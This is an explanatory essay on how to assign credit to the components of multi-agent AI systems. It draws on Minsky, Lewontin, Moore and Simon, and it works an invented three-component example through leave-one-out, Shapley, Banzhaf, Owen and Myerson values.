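# Assigning value and credit to the components of AI systems

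## What does it mean to give credit to one part of an AI system?

Credit assignment means working out how much each part of a system, or each step of its work, contributed to a result. Credit for a bad result is called blame. The problem arises when several things produce an outcome together and an observer can measure only the outcome, as when a team wins a match or a long computation ends in a wrong answer. It now matters in practice for artificial intelligence because many AI systems combine several language models, tools and pieces of ordinary software to work on a task.

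Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described one such system for writing software. It has three agents (language models that act over many steps and can use tools): a planner, a generator and an evaluator. Together they built complete applications in coding sessions that ran for hours without human help. An earlier version had two agents. One broke a product description into a list of tasks, and the other built the features one at a time and left structured notes for the next session. If an application from the three-agent system works, that alone doesn't show whether the planner divided the job well, the generator was good enough to succeed with almost any plan, or the evaluator caught a fatal error late on.

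A component is any part of an AI system that an engineer can remove, replace or change separately. Agents, prompts, tools and single units inside a neural network are all components. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes several common kinds. A retriever fetches text from a database or search index and adds it to the model's input, since the model's own knowledge stops at its training. A tool executor passes exact computation to a program such as a code interpreter. A guardrail filters the model's inputs and outputs. Some systems also have an orchestrator, an agent that assigns subtasks to other agents and combines their results. In Anthropic's research system, for example, a lead agent delegates to specialised agents that run in parallel. The harness is the software around a model that manages its context, tools,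 memory and retries.

### Why feedback arrives for the whole

The natural test of a system is whether it did the job. In its guidance on evaluation, Anthropic gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may report that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Checking the database tests the model, the harness and the tools together. Repeating such checks over many tasks gives a system score, the number by which people judge the whole system, such as its success rate.

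Engineers can also grade each step, and for simple tasks they do. This becomes risky with harder tasks, because a system can reach a correct result by a route that nobody foresaw. For such tasks, Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, a guide to testing coding agents, recommends checking the outcome rather than enforcing a fixed sequence of tool calls. Intermediate steps also often have no known correct answer to check against. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed credit assignment methods for language models, and two researchers coded 42 of the papers in detail. In 32 of them, the proposed method was at least partly a response to the difficulty of verifying intermediate steps.

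Longer runs make the shortage of information worse. Zhang cites a set-up on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, in which agents took about 64 turns and used about 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per run. Each run ends with one bit of feedback, success or failure. If a training method spreads this feedback evenly over a failed run, it penalizes an early mistake with a tool no more than each of the sound actions that followed it.

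### Minsky's formulation

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the problem in his 1961 survey of the field, "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence". He observed that a game of chess or checkers has a definite criterion of success, but that "each ultimate success (or failure) is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". The problem is how a learning machine should divide the credit for a win among those decisions.

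Minsky allowed that the obvious method, splitting credit equally among decisions, works in special situations where the decisions are nearly independent of one another. If a task involves a million decisions, each gets a millionth of the credit. But he added that machines of this sort are correspondingly weak at solving problems. Harder problems require decisions that build on other decisions, and then there is little reason to split credit equally.

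His example of failure was a program by R. M. Friedberg, designed to learn to write programs. It generated random sequences of 64 instructions for a simple simulated computer, ran them, and after each success raised the chance that the same instructions would appear again in the same places. It solved some extremely simple problems, but took on the order of a thousand times longer than blind chance. Minsky traced the failure to the unit of credit. An instruction is useful only in combination with others, so credit for a working program belongs to functional groups such as subroutines, and rewarding individual instructions mostly rewards those that were there by accident. Assigning credit therefore requires choosing the units before the formula, and a bad choice of units can ruin the result under any formula.

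Minsky, like Allen Newell, proposed getting more feedback. Newell doubted that "win, lose or draw" gave a machine enough information to learn in any practical amount of time, so he proposed breaking the problem into subgoals and reinforcing those the machine achieved. Arthur Samuel's checkers program already used a similar approach, which let it learn at every move instead of once per game. It compared its quick estimate of a position with the estimate it reached by looking several moves ahead, and used the difference to correct itself.

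### Which step, and which part

Later researchers split Minsky's question in two. One part, temporal credit assignment, is the problem of determining which action in a sequence led to the outcome. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) takes its meaning of "temporal" directly from Minsky's sentence about internal decisions. Chess remains the standard example because the reward comes only at the end of the game. The last move before a reward does not automatically deserve the credit, because an action also changes the state of the environment and so affects rewards that arrive much later (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, 2026).

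Tavakoli, in *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, defines structural credit assignment as dividing credit for an action's outcome among the component structures, or internal decisions, that may have helped to produce the action. Researchers apply the term both to the adjustable parameters of a neural network and to whole agents. Agogino and Tumer, in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, illustrate the second case with robot soccer, where a learning algorithm has to judge one player's role in the team's win.

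When a system of several agents works for hours, credit must be divided both across time and among the agents. *Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this case, in which the team receives one reward at the end and the method must work out when the important contributions occurred and which agents made them.

The two problems are also closer in form than they look, and Agogino and Tumer showed how to turn a temporal problem into a structural one. For example, a single agent might move across a grid and collect rewards. Each square can be given its own decision-maker, which chooses before the run begins which way the agent will leave that square. The agent then only follows these directions, so the question of which move mattered becomes one of which decision-maker mattered, and methods for teams can be applied to it.

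To measure one decision-maker's effect, Agogino and Tumer had to compare the actual run with one in which that decision-maker did nothing. Doing nothing had no meaning in the original problem, so they defined it as a move into a dead end that yields no further reward, and noted that other definitions were possible. An engineer who wants to know what a planner contributes to a coding system faces the same choice. She might delete the planner, run it on a cheaper model, or give it a one-line prompt. Each is an intervention, a change an experimenter makes to a component to test its contribution, and each makes a different comparison.

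### What people want credit for

The essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* defines credit assignment broadly, as using feedback on how well a task is going to improve a strategy made of interacting pieces. Under this definition, voters assign credit when they judge a candidate by past performance, and so does a court when it determines fault and compensation. This breadth is useful, but it obscures the quite different purposes for which people assign credit.

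Minsky had training in mind, where a component changes in response to its credit, so the training signal has to favour changes that help the whole system. An engineer repairing a system instead needs to know where a change would raise the score most. A component's current contribution can be a poor guide to that. An essential component contributes a great deal but may have no room for improvement, while a mediocre one could be easy to fix. The essay gives the example of a company with low profits. Its managers trace the low profits to causes such as weak sales or high production costs, and they set aside a general downturn because it reflects nothing about the company's strategy. They rely largely on their knowledge of how the business works to assign credit.

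A buyer, or an engineer who wants to reuse a component, asks how much it will add in a particular setting and compared with what. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review of research on tools for language-model agents, discusses an experiment comparing retrievers, which select suitable tools for a model. One arm used a retriever named Re-Invoke, another used the retriever trained for a system named ToolLLM, and the third supplied reference tools without retrieval. The model had tools in every arm, so the experiment can help someone choose between retrievers for that model and that test, but it can't help them decide whether to give the model tools at all.

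When credit determines payment or blame, people or programs can gain from how it is divided. In the 1970s the computer scientist John Holland began work on classifier systems, collections of small rules that act together and compete for influence. Under an early scheme, the bucket brigade, a rule that produced good output received a reward and passed reward back to the rules that had activated it, so it could reach the first rules in a long chain. But a rule could also accumulate reward by activating useful rules while contributing nothing itself. In response, one school of researchers stopped dividing credit among rules and scored entire sets of them, keeping or discarding each set as a unit.

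One number may not serve all these purposes. Zhang points out that a measure of credit depends on which alternative action is used for comparison, what happens afterwards and how someone scores the result, and that changing any of these defines a different quantity. A credit figure is therefore incomplete unless its author states the comparison behind it.

### A system with three components

An invented system illustrates these ideas. It answers questions using three components: a planner P, which breaks a question into steps; a solver S, which writes an answer; and a checker C, which inspects the answer and can send it back for another attempt. Without the planner, the solver works directly from the question; without the checker, the solver's first answer is final; and without the solver, there is no answer. The table gives the success rate of every combination of components on one fixed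 set of questions.

| Active components | Success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| P | 0 |
| C | 0 |
| P and C | 0 |
| S | 40 |
| P and S | 60 |
| S and C | 60 |
| P, S and C | 70 |

Each row is a coalition, the game theory term for a subset of the components that is active while the others are absent or replaced. The success rate is the system score. The table is the game's value function, *v*, which maps each coalition to its score, so *v*(PS) = 60 and *v*(PSC) = 70.

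A component's marginal contribution is the change in system score when it joins a given coalition. If the planner joins the solver alone, its marginal contribution is

*v*(PS) − *v*(S) = 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points.

If the checker is already in place when the planner joins, the figure is

*v*(PSC) − *v*(SC) = 70 − 60 = 10 percentage points.

Both calculations use the same planner and the same questions, but they add the planner to different sets of components. One plausible explanation is that a good plan prevents some of the mistakes the checker would otherwise have caught, so the planner adds less when the checker is already there.

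Someone who runs the solver by itself and is considering buying the planner should expect a gain of 20 points. Someone who also has the checker should expect 10. Both figures are correct because the planner's value depends on the starting point. Two common methods reduce such a table to one number per component. The leave-one-out score measures only the effect of removing a component from the full system, while the Shapley value averages a component's marginal contributions over all the orders in which the components could join.

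Tables of this kind exist for real systems, although each extra component doubles the number of coalitions. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports F1 scores for all 32 combinations of five components around a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Tool use alone scored 0.284, and every larger combination that included tool use scored lower, which shows that a component's marginal contribution can be negative.

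However, those figures came from a single run. When the experimenters repeated 16 of the combinations with ten random seeds, the average for tool use alone dropped to 0.233. The full set of five components averaged 0.177 and scored lower than tool use alone in eight of the ten repetitions, so adding the other four components does seem to hurt performance, at least for this model and these questions. For several smaller combinations, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance. Each entry in a measured table is an estimate, unlike the entries in the invented table, which are exact by stipulation. A marginal contribution is the difference between two entries, so it includes the errors of both.

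## When can a system's value be divided among its parts?

In the invented system, the planner adds less when the checker is already there. If every component instead added the same amount whatever else was running, each would have a single contribution, and the contributions would add up to the system score. This is the only case in which the score can be divided without choosing a rule for dividing it. Calculating how much of a system's score comes from components acting together shows how far the system is from this case.

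### Interaction terms

The calculation starts with the smallest coalitions and works upwards. Each single component gets the score it earns alone. Each pair gets whatever its score contains beyond the scores of its two members. A group of three gets what is left after subtracting the terms of all the single components and pairs inside it. In general, the term *d* for a coalition T is

*d*(T) = *v*(T) − the sum of *d*(R) over every smaller coalition R inside T.

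Economists call these terms Harsanyi dividends, after John Harsanyi, who introduced them in 1959. A term for two or more components is an interaction, the part of the score that none of them earns without the others. (If a system scores something with no components at all, for instance by guessing on multiple-choice questions, that baseline has to come off every score first.)

| Coalition | Score | Terms already counted | Its own term |
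|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P and S | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| S and C | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| P and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P, S and C | 70 | 80 | −10 |

The terms in the last column add up to 70, the score of the full system. The solver accounts for 40 of those points on its own, and the other 30 come from interactions.

A component's marginal contribution to a coalition is the sum of the terms added when it joins. Adding the planner to the solver adds the planner's own term, 0, and the planner-solver term, 20, so the planner contributes 20. Adding it to the solver and checker together also adds the planner-checker term, 0, and the three-way term, −10, so it contributes only 10. A component contributes the same amount to every coalition if and only if every interaction that includes it is zero. If all the interactions in a system are zero, the score is additive,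 meaning that each coalition's score is the sum of its members' scores alone.

The positive terms mark complements, which are components that achieve more together than the sum of what they achieve separately. A plan is worthless until something carries it out, and a checker needs an answer to check. The −10 marks an overlap between the planner and the checker. With the solver present, each adds 20 points on its own, but together they add only 30, so they are substitutes, meaning that having one lowers the value of the other. Without the solver, they are neither substitutes nor complements, because their pair term is zero. If the full system had scored 80, there would be no overlap, but the score still couldn't be divided among the components, because the solver would still interact with the planner and with the checker.

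A system's score is additive if every combination of components scores the sum of what its members score alone. For example, if the solver scored 40 alone, the planner 20 and the checker 10, all three together would score 70. But a planner doesn't normally answer questions without a solver, so it would score zero alone. More generally, if a system scores zero whenever one essential component is missing, every other component scores zero alone, and additivity would require it to contribute zero to every combination. So a system built around one indispensable language model can't have an additive score unless the other components add nothing to it. This applies when the experimenter deletes components. If she replaces them with weaker versions, the system still produces answers and its score could be additive.

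Dividing the 30 points of interaction requires a rule. The Shapley value splits each term equally among its members, which gives the planner 10 points from the 20-point term it shares with the solver. Economists have also proposed splitting each term in proportion to what its members score alone, which gives the planner none of those 20 points. If each term can be divided among its members in any way, the planner's total can be anywhere from −10 to 20 points, and the three totals still add up to 70.

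The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a system answers a question correctly only when a retriever finds the right document and a reader reads it correctly. If each succeeds half the time and their failures are independent, the system scores 25 per cent. Raising the retriever's success rate to 80 per cent raises the score to 40 per cent, raising the reader's to 75 per cent raises it to 37.5, and doing both raises it to 60. The separate gains are 15 and 12.5 points but the joint gain is 35, so the interaction accounts for 7.5 points. There is no interaction when gains are measured as ratios, because the better retriever multiplies the score by 1.6 and the better reader multiplies it by 1.5, in either order. The gains therefore add up exactly if the score is converted to logarithms. But if a buyer pays for each extra correct answer, the 7.5 points still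 have to be divided between the two components.

Nobody can show from measured scores that an interaction is exactly zero, because each interaction term combines several noisy scores. If each of the four non-zero scores in the running example came from its own random sample of 400 questions, the standard error of the three-way term (the typical size of its chance error) would be nearly 5 points, about half the size of the term.

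### Two men and a wall

The biologist Richard Lewontin reached the same condition in a dispute over how much of a trait such as height comes from genes and how much from the environment. Lewontin (1974) argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* that such shares exist only when the causes are fully independent. He compared the question with dividing the credit for a wall that two men have built. If each man lays bricks, the credit can be divided by counting the bricks each laid. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks is absurd.

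In the notation above, the two men who both lay bricks have an interaction of zero, because one builds 300 bricks' worth of wall alone, the other builds 200, and together they build 500. The mortar mixer and the bricklayer can build nothing alone, so the whole wall is interaction. Even in the case of the two men who lay bricks, dividing the value by counting bricks assumes that neither could have done the other's share. If there were only 500 bricks and either man had time to lay them all, we could still count the bricks each man laid, but taking one man away would leave the wall just as high. Two coding agents that work through the same short list of bugs are in this position, and counting the bugs each one fixed would overstate what the team loses without it.

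Geneticists got around the problem with the analysis of variance. They divided the variation in height across a population, rather than one person's height, into parts associated with differences in genes, differences in environment, the interaction between the two, and error. Lewontin objected that this answers a different question, and that the answer depends on which genes and environments are common in the population.

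The same is true of the running example. Suppose many firms use the solver, and some add the planner or the checker. The same planner has an average effect across firms of 11 points if nine in ten have the checker, and 19 points if one in ten has it.

Lewontin also pointed out that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. If half the firms have the planner and nine in ten have the checker, independently of each other, the variance of their scores is about 53. If all the firms drop the checker, that source of variation is gone, but the variance rises to 100 because the planner affects scores more when there is no checker.

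He wanted instead the full table of outcomes for every combination of genotype and environment, which biologists call the norm of reaction. The table of coalition scores is its counterpart. Such tables were rare even for laboratory animals, but he could plot one from earlier measurements of how well fruit fly larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures. Many of the lines crossed, so a chromosome that gave better survival than another at one temperature gave worse survival at a different temperature.

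Lewontin accepted that the analysis of variance recovers causal relations when effects are additive, and he thought this was why people assume additivity so readily. One justification he rejected for this assumption was that a study had found only small interactions. A study that covers a narrow range of conditions will usually underestimate the interactions across the whole range. For example, an engineer who slightly rewords two prompts in a working system may find that the effects are additive, but she can infer little from this about what would happen if she replaced the underlying model.

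His argument still allows us to ask whether a part mattered at all. Sober (1988), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, distinguishes whether a cause mattered from how much it mattered. For a particle that gravity and an electrical force accelerate together, physics can answer both questions, because Newton's law gives one force, Coulomb's law gives the other, and the two forces add. For the mortar mixer, only the first question has an answer. There would be no wall without him, so he mattered, but no fraction of the wall is his. Likewise, the planner matters to the full system, since removing it lowers the score by 10 points. Those 10 points are a share of the system's 70 points only if someone adopts a rule that counts them as one.

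Some philosophers think that causation comes in degrees, in which case how much each part contributed would have an answer before we chose any rule for dividing credit. *How Much Did Each of the Authors Contribute?* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) sets out one argument that degrees follow from the correct theory of causation, using David Lewis's theory as an example. The argument is only as strong as the theory it relies on. Even if causes do differ in strength, their strengths may not add up to the size of the effect, as dividing a score requires.

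### Organic unities

G. E. Moore described the same problem in moral philosophy seventy years before Lewontin. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argued that the value of a whole "bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts". He meant intrinsic value, the value a thing has in itself, apart from its effects. His example was the awareness of a beautiful object. He thought that a beautiful object nobody perceives has little or no value, and that awareness as such adds little, since awareness of a dull object may be worth nothing. But he thought awareness of the beautiful object is worth a great deal. Moore called such a whole organic.

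Roderick Chisholm, a later philosopher, gave an example that resembles substitutes. Seeing a certain painting may be slightly better than hearing a certain piece of music, yet someone who is also going to see a nearly identical painting may do better to choose the music. If values added, this reversal couldn't happen, because adding the same thing to both options would leave the better one ahead. Engineers can look for similar reversals to show that the values of a system's components don't add. For example, one model may beat another when each works alone but lose to it when each is paired with a third model, because the first model repeats the third's mistakes. Finding no reversal doesn't show that the values add, since the running example contains none and isn't additive.

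Moore held that a part has the same value inside a whole as outside it, and that any extra value belongs to the whole. *Two Kinds of Organic Unity* (Hurka 1998) contrasts this with a reading defended by Christine Korsgaard, on which the parts themselves change in value when they enter a whole, so there is no extra value to assign. Hurka shows that the two readings can always agree on the total. On Moore's reading, which uses interaction terms, the solver is worth 40, the planner 0 and their combination a further 20. On the other reading, which uses marginal contributions, the planner is worth 20 when the solver is present, so the total is still 60.

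The second reading has a difficulty. One could equally say that the planner is still worth 0 and the solver's value has risen to 60, because the total doesn't determine which part changed.

Philosophers nevertheless disagree about which reading is true of intrinsic value. In *Are there organic unities?* (2003), Dancy argues that even intrinsic value varies with context, because of the link between values and reasons. In *Two kinds of holism about values* (2007), Campbell Brown replies that one can't hold both that values add and that a part's value never varies. Moore gives up the first claim and Dancy the second. Brown prefers Moore's choice, partly because it avoids positing more values than necessary.

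The arithmetic carries over to performance, since a sum works the same way for success rates as for goodness, but Moore's claim that a part keeps its value does not. Moore distinguished the parts of a good thing from the means to it. The thing cannot exist without its parts, but it would be just as good without the means if it could exist without them. A correct answer is just as correct if no planner helped to produce it, so in Moore's terms the planner is a means. He accepted that a means can have good results in some circumstances and bad ones in others. His reason for holding a part's value constant applies to intrinsic value, which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Value Theory* explains, he took to depend only on a thing's intrinsic properties, but a planner's effect on a success rate depends on the solver, the questions and much else outside the planner.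 Another difference is practical, since an engineer can remove the planner and measure what happens.

Some philosophers hold that the best things in life combine pleasure with something worthwhile, as when someone enjoys poetry, and that the combination is an organic unity, worth more than the sum of its parts. Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, points out that the pleasure has to be pleasure in the poetry. Someone who reads a poem without enjoying it while enjoying some chocolate gets no extra value. If we describe the relevant part as a fitting pleasure, the value of the whole may be just the sum of the values of its parts, which would count against calling it an organic unity.

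Engineers can also change what counts as one part. If the planner and solver are treated as one component, that component scores 60 alone, the checker scores 0 and the two together score 70. The interaction falls from 30 points to 10, but the engineer no longer has a separate figure for the planner. Minsky's advice to credit subroutines rather than single instructions is similar. Merging all three components would remove the remaining interaction, but would leave no separate parts to divide the value among.

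### Nearly decomposable systems

People can build and repair complicated things one part at a time, even though almost every useful system has interactions. The best-known explanation comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), he observed that complex systems often have a hierarchy of parts within parts. He agreed that the whole is more than the sum of its parts, in the practical sense that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction can find it hard to work out what the whole will do.

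A hierarchical system is easier to analyze when it is nearly decomposable, meaning that interactions within each part are much denser and faster than interactions between parts. Athenarium's *Stacking dolls, hierarchies, and complex systems* quotes a later commentary in which Mie Augier and Simon give the example of organisms, which divide into organs, then tissues, then cells. In such a system, one can study the fast activity inside a part while treating the rest as roughly fixed, then study the slow exchanges between parts without following every internal detail. Simon added that we might be largely unable to understand a complex system that lacks this structure, because the calculation would exceed our memory and computing power.

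Many AI systems look nearly decomposable. A planner may generate thousands of tokens but pass the solver a plan of only ten lines. This is a good reason to build and test the two separately, with the plan's format as the boundary between them, but not to assume that their contributions add. Simon's condition concerns how much and how often parts affect one another, whereas an interaction term measures the value of those effects. One short message can account for the entire 20-point gain from using the planner and solver together.

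An engineer also cannot assume that interactions between parts stay weak. Lewontin considered it a prejudice to believe that separate effects usually outweigh interactions. He noted that as a dynamic system approaches equilibrium, the separate effects can fade and the interactions can dominate. Something similar could happen to an AI system whose developers have spent months adjusting each prompt to suit the others. *Simon on complexity* (2013) criticizes Simon more broadly for keeping to hierarchy and near-decomposability as late as 1996 and never taking up the assumptions of later work on complex adaptive systems. It is best to test each system for near-decomposability, for instance by replacing one part and checking whether the others still behave as they did.

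### Whole, part or context

One response is that value belongs only to the whole, and the mortar case supports this. Moore agreed only in part. He denied that a part gains any value from belonging to a valuable whole, but he held that a part which is good in itself stays good inside one. For performance, the whole-only view discards information that anyone deciding which components to keep would need. Dropping the planner from the full system lowers the score by 10 points, while dropping the solver lowers it by 70. The view also leaves unclear what counts as the whole. The question-answering system might itself be one component of a company's customer service, and by the same reasoning it would then have no value.

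The opposite view, that each part has its own value and keeps it from system to system, is correct for performance when every interaction is zero and wrong otherwise. Chappell's *Value Holism* challenges the ethical version, value atomism, which holds that a part's contribution depends only on its own non-relational features. Someone could defend the view for performance by defining a component's value as the score it gets when run alone. The solver would then be worth 40, the planner and checker nothing, and 30 of the system's 70 points would belong to no component.

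On the remaining view, a component has a value only relative to a context and a comparison. "The planner is worth 10 points" is incomplete, but "on these questions, deleting the planner from the full system lowers the score by 10 points" is true, and another engineer can check it. This view also covers the additive case, where the context makes no difference. It also explains how a worker who mixes mortar can be indispensable to a bricklayer but useless alone.

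The drawback of valuing a component separately for each set it could join is the number of values this produces. The planner has four marginal contributions: 0 on its own, 0 with the checker, 20 with the solver and 10 with both. In a system of five components, each component has sixteen. Brown's complaint about multiplying values without need has less force here than in ethics, because buyers who own different components face different choices. But a bonus or a licence fee has to be a single figure, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each set.

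## How is a component's contribution calculated?

The common formulas for credit handle this by taking a weighted average of a component's marginal contributions. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, use a general form that amounts to

credit of *i* = the sum, over every coalition T without *i*, of *w*(T) × [*v*(T with *i*) − *v*(T)],

where *w*(T) is the weight on coalition T. Choosing a formula mostly means choosing these weights.

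### Leave-one-out

The leave-one-out score puts all the weight on the coalition that contains every other component. If N is the full system,

LOO(*i*) = *v*(N) − *v*(N without *i*).

In the running example, this gives

- planner: 70 − 60 = 10
- solver: 70 − 0 = 70
- checker: 70 − 60 = 10

The three scores add up to 90 points, although the system scores 70. The extra 20 points come from counting interactions more than once. Removing a component also removes every interaction term that includes it, so a two-component term counts in two scores and a three-component term in three. The total is therefore 40 + (2 × 20) + (2 × 20) − (3 × 10) = 90. Each score correctly gives the loss from removing one component alone, but the losses can't all happen together. Once the solver is removed, the score is zero, so removing the planner as well doesn't lower it.

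The leave-one-out method needs only *n* + 1 scores for a system with *n* components, one for the full system and one for each version with a single component removed.

### The Shapley value

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for assigning credit in which the credits always add up to the score of the full system. The components are added to an empty system one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in score when it is added. A component's credit depends on the order, so the rule averages it over all possible orders, of which there are six for three components.

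| Order of joining | Planner | Solver | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, S, C | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| P, C, S | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| S, P, C | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| S, C, P | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| C, P, S | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| C, S, P | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| Average | 6.7 | 56.7 | 6.7 |

Every row adds up to 70 because its steps lead from the empty system to the full one, so the averages also add up to 70. The orders are used only for averaging and don't reflect the order in which the components run. For example, the planner joins last in two of the six rows, although it always runs before the solver.

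With more components, it is quicker to group the orders by coalition. The Shapley value of component *i* is

*φ*(*i*) = the sum, over every coalition T without *i*, of [|T|! × (*n* − |T| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(T with *i*) − *v*(T)].

Here |T| is the number of components in T, and *k*! is the number of orders in which *k* things can be arranged. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of T join before *i*. With three components, it is 1/3 when T is empty or contains both of the others, and 1/6 when T contains one of them. The planner's contribution is therefore (1/3 × 0) + (1/6 × 20) + (1/6 × 0) + (1/3 × 10) = 6.7. Splitting each interaction term equally among its members gives the same answer, since 20/2 − 10/3 = 6.7.

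### Shapley's four conditions

Shapley proved that only this rule meets four conditions, which game theorists call axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the score of the full system.
- Symmetry: two components that add the same amount to every coalition get equal credit.
- Null player: a component that never changes the score gets nothing.
- Additivity: if two tables of scores are added together, each component's credit is the sum of its credits under the two tables.

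*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) explains how the conditions apply to interaction terms. Additivity allows us to divide each term separately. The null player condition gives nothing to components outside the term, efficiency gives the whole term to its members, and symmetry makes their shares equal. The four conditions together therefore determine each component's share. The leave-one-out score meets every condition except efficiency.

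Each condition also depends on an assumption about the AI system. For efficiency, the assumption is that the listed components share the whole score, with none of it due to the harness or to an easy set of questions. For symmetry, it is that only the scores matter. Swapping the planner and the checker leaves the table unchanged, so they get equal credit, and would even if the planner cost ten times as much to run.

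The null player condition is appropriate only if the test covers what the component is for. A guardrail that blocks dangerous requests gets no credit on a test that contains no dangerous requests. Additivity suits a success rate because the rate is an average over questions, so an engineer can calculate a component's credit for each question and then average the results. It is much less helpful for scores that aren't averages over questions.

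### Banzhaf, Owen and Myerson values

The Banzhaf value, which the lawyer John Banzhaf developed in the 1960s to measure voting power, gives every coalition the same weight. The planner's four marginal contributions are 0, 0, 20 and 10, so its Banzhaf value is their average, 7.5. The solver gets 57.5 and the checker 7.5. Equal weights violate efficiency, so the three values add up to 72.5 rather than to the value of the full system.

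The Owen value keeps efficiency but accounts for groups by using only the orders in which a group's members join one after another. If one company supplies the planner and the solver as a package, four of the six orders remain. The checker's credit falls from 6.7 to 5 because the calculation now excludes the order solver, checker, planner, in which the checker adds 20 points.

The Myerson value accounts for which components can communicate with each other. If a coalition splits into pieces with no link between them, its score is the sum of the pieces' separate scores. The Shapley formula then divides credit using these revised scores. Suppose the solver and the checker can exchange messages only through the planner. Without the planner they can't cooperate, so their joint score drops from 60 to 40. The planner's credit doubles to 13.3 because it now includes credit for connecting the other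 two.

| Method | Planner | Solver | Checker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 10 | 70 | 10 | 90 |
| Shapley | 6.7 | 56.7 | 6.7 | 70 |
| Banzhaf | 7.5 | 57.5 | 7.5 | 72.5 |
| Owen, planner and solver grouped | 7.5 | 57.5 | 5 | 70 |
| Myerson, all messages through the planner | 13.3 | 53.3 | 3.3 | 70 |

The Owen and Myerson values need information that isn't in the table of scores and that an engineer can get wrong. If she has already run the solver and checker together and measured a score of 60, she has no reason to replace it with 40.

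### The cost of the calculation

Calculating an exact Shapley value for a system with n components requires a score for all 2ⁿ coalitions, which is more than a million for twenty components. Each score requires a run through the whole test set. *More Is Not Always Better* tested all 32 combinations of five components on 100 questions per combination, for a total of 3,200 questions for one model on one benchmark.

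Sampling reduces the number of scores needed. The engineer draws some orders at random, adds the components in each order, and averages the changes in score for each component. The average is right in expectation, and its chance error depends on how much a component's contribution varies from one order to another. The planner's six contributions have a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, so 100 random orders would give a standard error of about 0.75. Halving the error takes four times as many orders. For twenty components, 1,000 random orders need at most 20,000 scores, about 2 per cent of the number needed to cover every coalition. KernelSHAP instead scores a sample of coalitions and estimates the Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model to those scores.

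Neither technique removes the errors in the coalitions' scores. If each coalition answers only 50 questions, drawing more orders won't make up for the small test.

### Shapley values for real agents

When a system has only a few components, researchers can still score every coalition. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, *More Is Not Always Better* gives tool use a Shapley value of 19.4 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B. Reflection, in which the model reviews its own work, gets 6.5, structured reasoning 2.3, memory 1.5 and planning −5.7. The five values add up to the full system's accuracy, 24 per cent. Because planning's value is negative, the other four add up to more than that.

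In *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the Shapley value to decide which components of an agent to upgrade to a better model. Their method, ShapleyFlow, divides an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection. All four components are always present and start on the same small model, Llama-3-8B. A component joins the coalition when the experimenters switch it to the model under test. The credits therefore add up to the gain from upgrading all four components, not to the agent's whole score.

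The paper that introduced the CapaBench benchmark tested nine models on it, in all 2⁴ = 16 combinations of upgrades. The benchmark has over 1,500 tasks in seven areas: shopping, navigation, ticket ordering, mathematics, theorem proving, operating systems and robot cooperation.

For example, the agent solved 21.6 per cent of 250 algebra problems with Llama in all four places and 84.4 per cent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in all four. Applying the formula to the 16 success rates assigns 39.8 points of this 62.8-point gain to action, 17.7 to reasoning, 3.1 to reflection and 2.1 to planning.

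The effect of upgrading planning depended on the other upgrades. Upgrading planning alone lowered the success rate from 21.6 to 18.4 per cent, but upgrading it after reasoning and action raised the rate from 69.6 to 78 per cent. The small credits for planning and reflection could be due to chance, because a success rate near 20 per cent on 250 problems has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

Yang, Huang and colleagues reported in *Who's the MVP?* (2025), an earlier version of the study, that credit also varied with the task. In theorem proving, upgrading to Claude raised the success rate by about 80 points, of which action received 66. In operating-system tasks, it raised the rate by about 60 points, of which reasoning received 46 and action only 7. Reflection received little credit in any area. The 2026 version suggests that a model can be good at analysing its mistakes without this raising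 its success rate.

Yang and colleagues then built a mixed agent for each area, using the model with the highest Shapley value for each component. The mixture beat the best single model in four areas, for example by 67.2 to 62.9 per cent in ticket ordering. It tied in two areas and lost in mathematics, where it scored 83.8 per cent against 86.6 for an agent that used Qwen2.5-32B for all four components. High Shapley values don't guarantee a good mixture, because each value comes from combinations of Llama with one other model, while the mixture may combine several models that Yang and colleagues had not tested together.

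They also checked whether the starting model mattered by replacing Llama with GPT-3.5 Turbo in the robot tasks. For reasoning, 92 per cent of the pairs of test models kept the same order. For reflection, only 58 per cent did, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The study reports an overall rate of 85 per cent, but the average of its four rates is 77 per cent.

### Coalitions that cannot run

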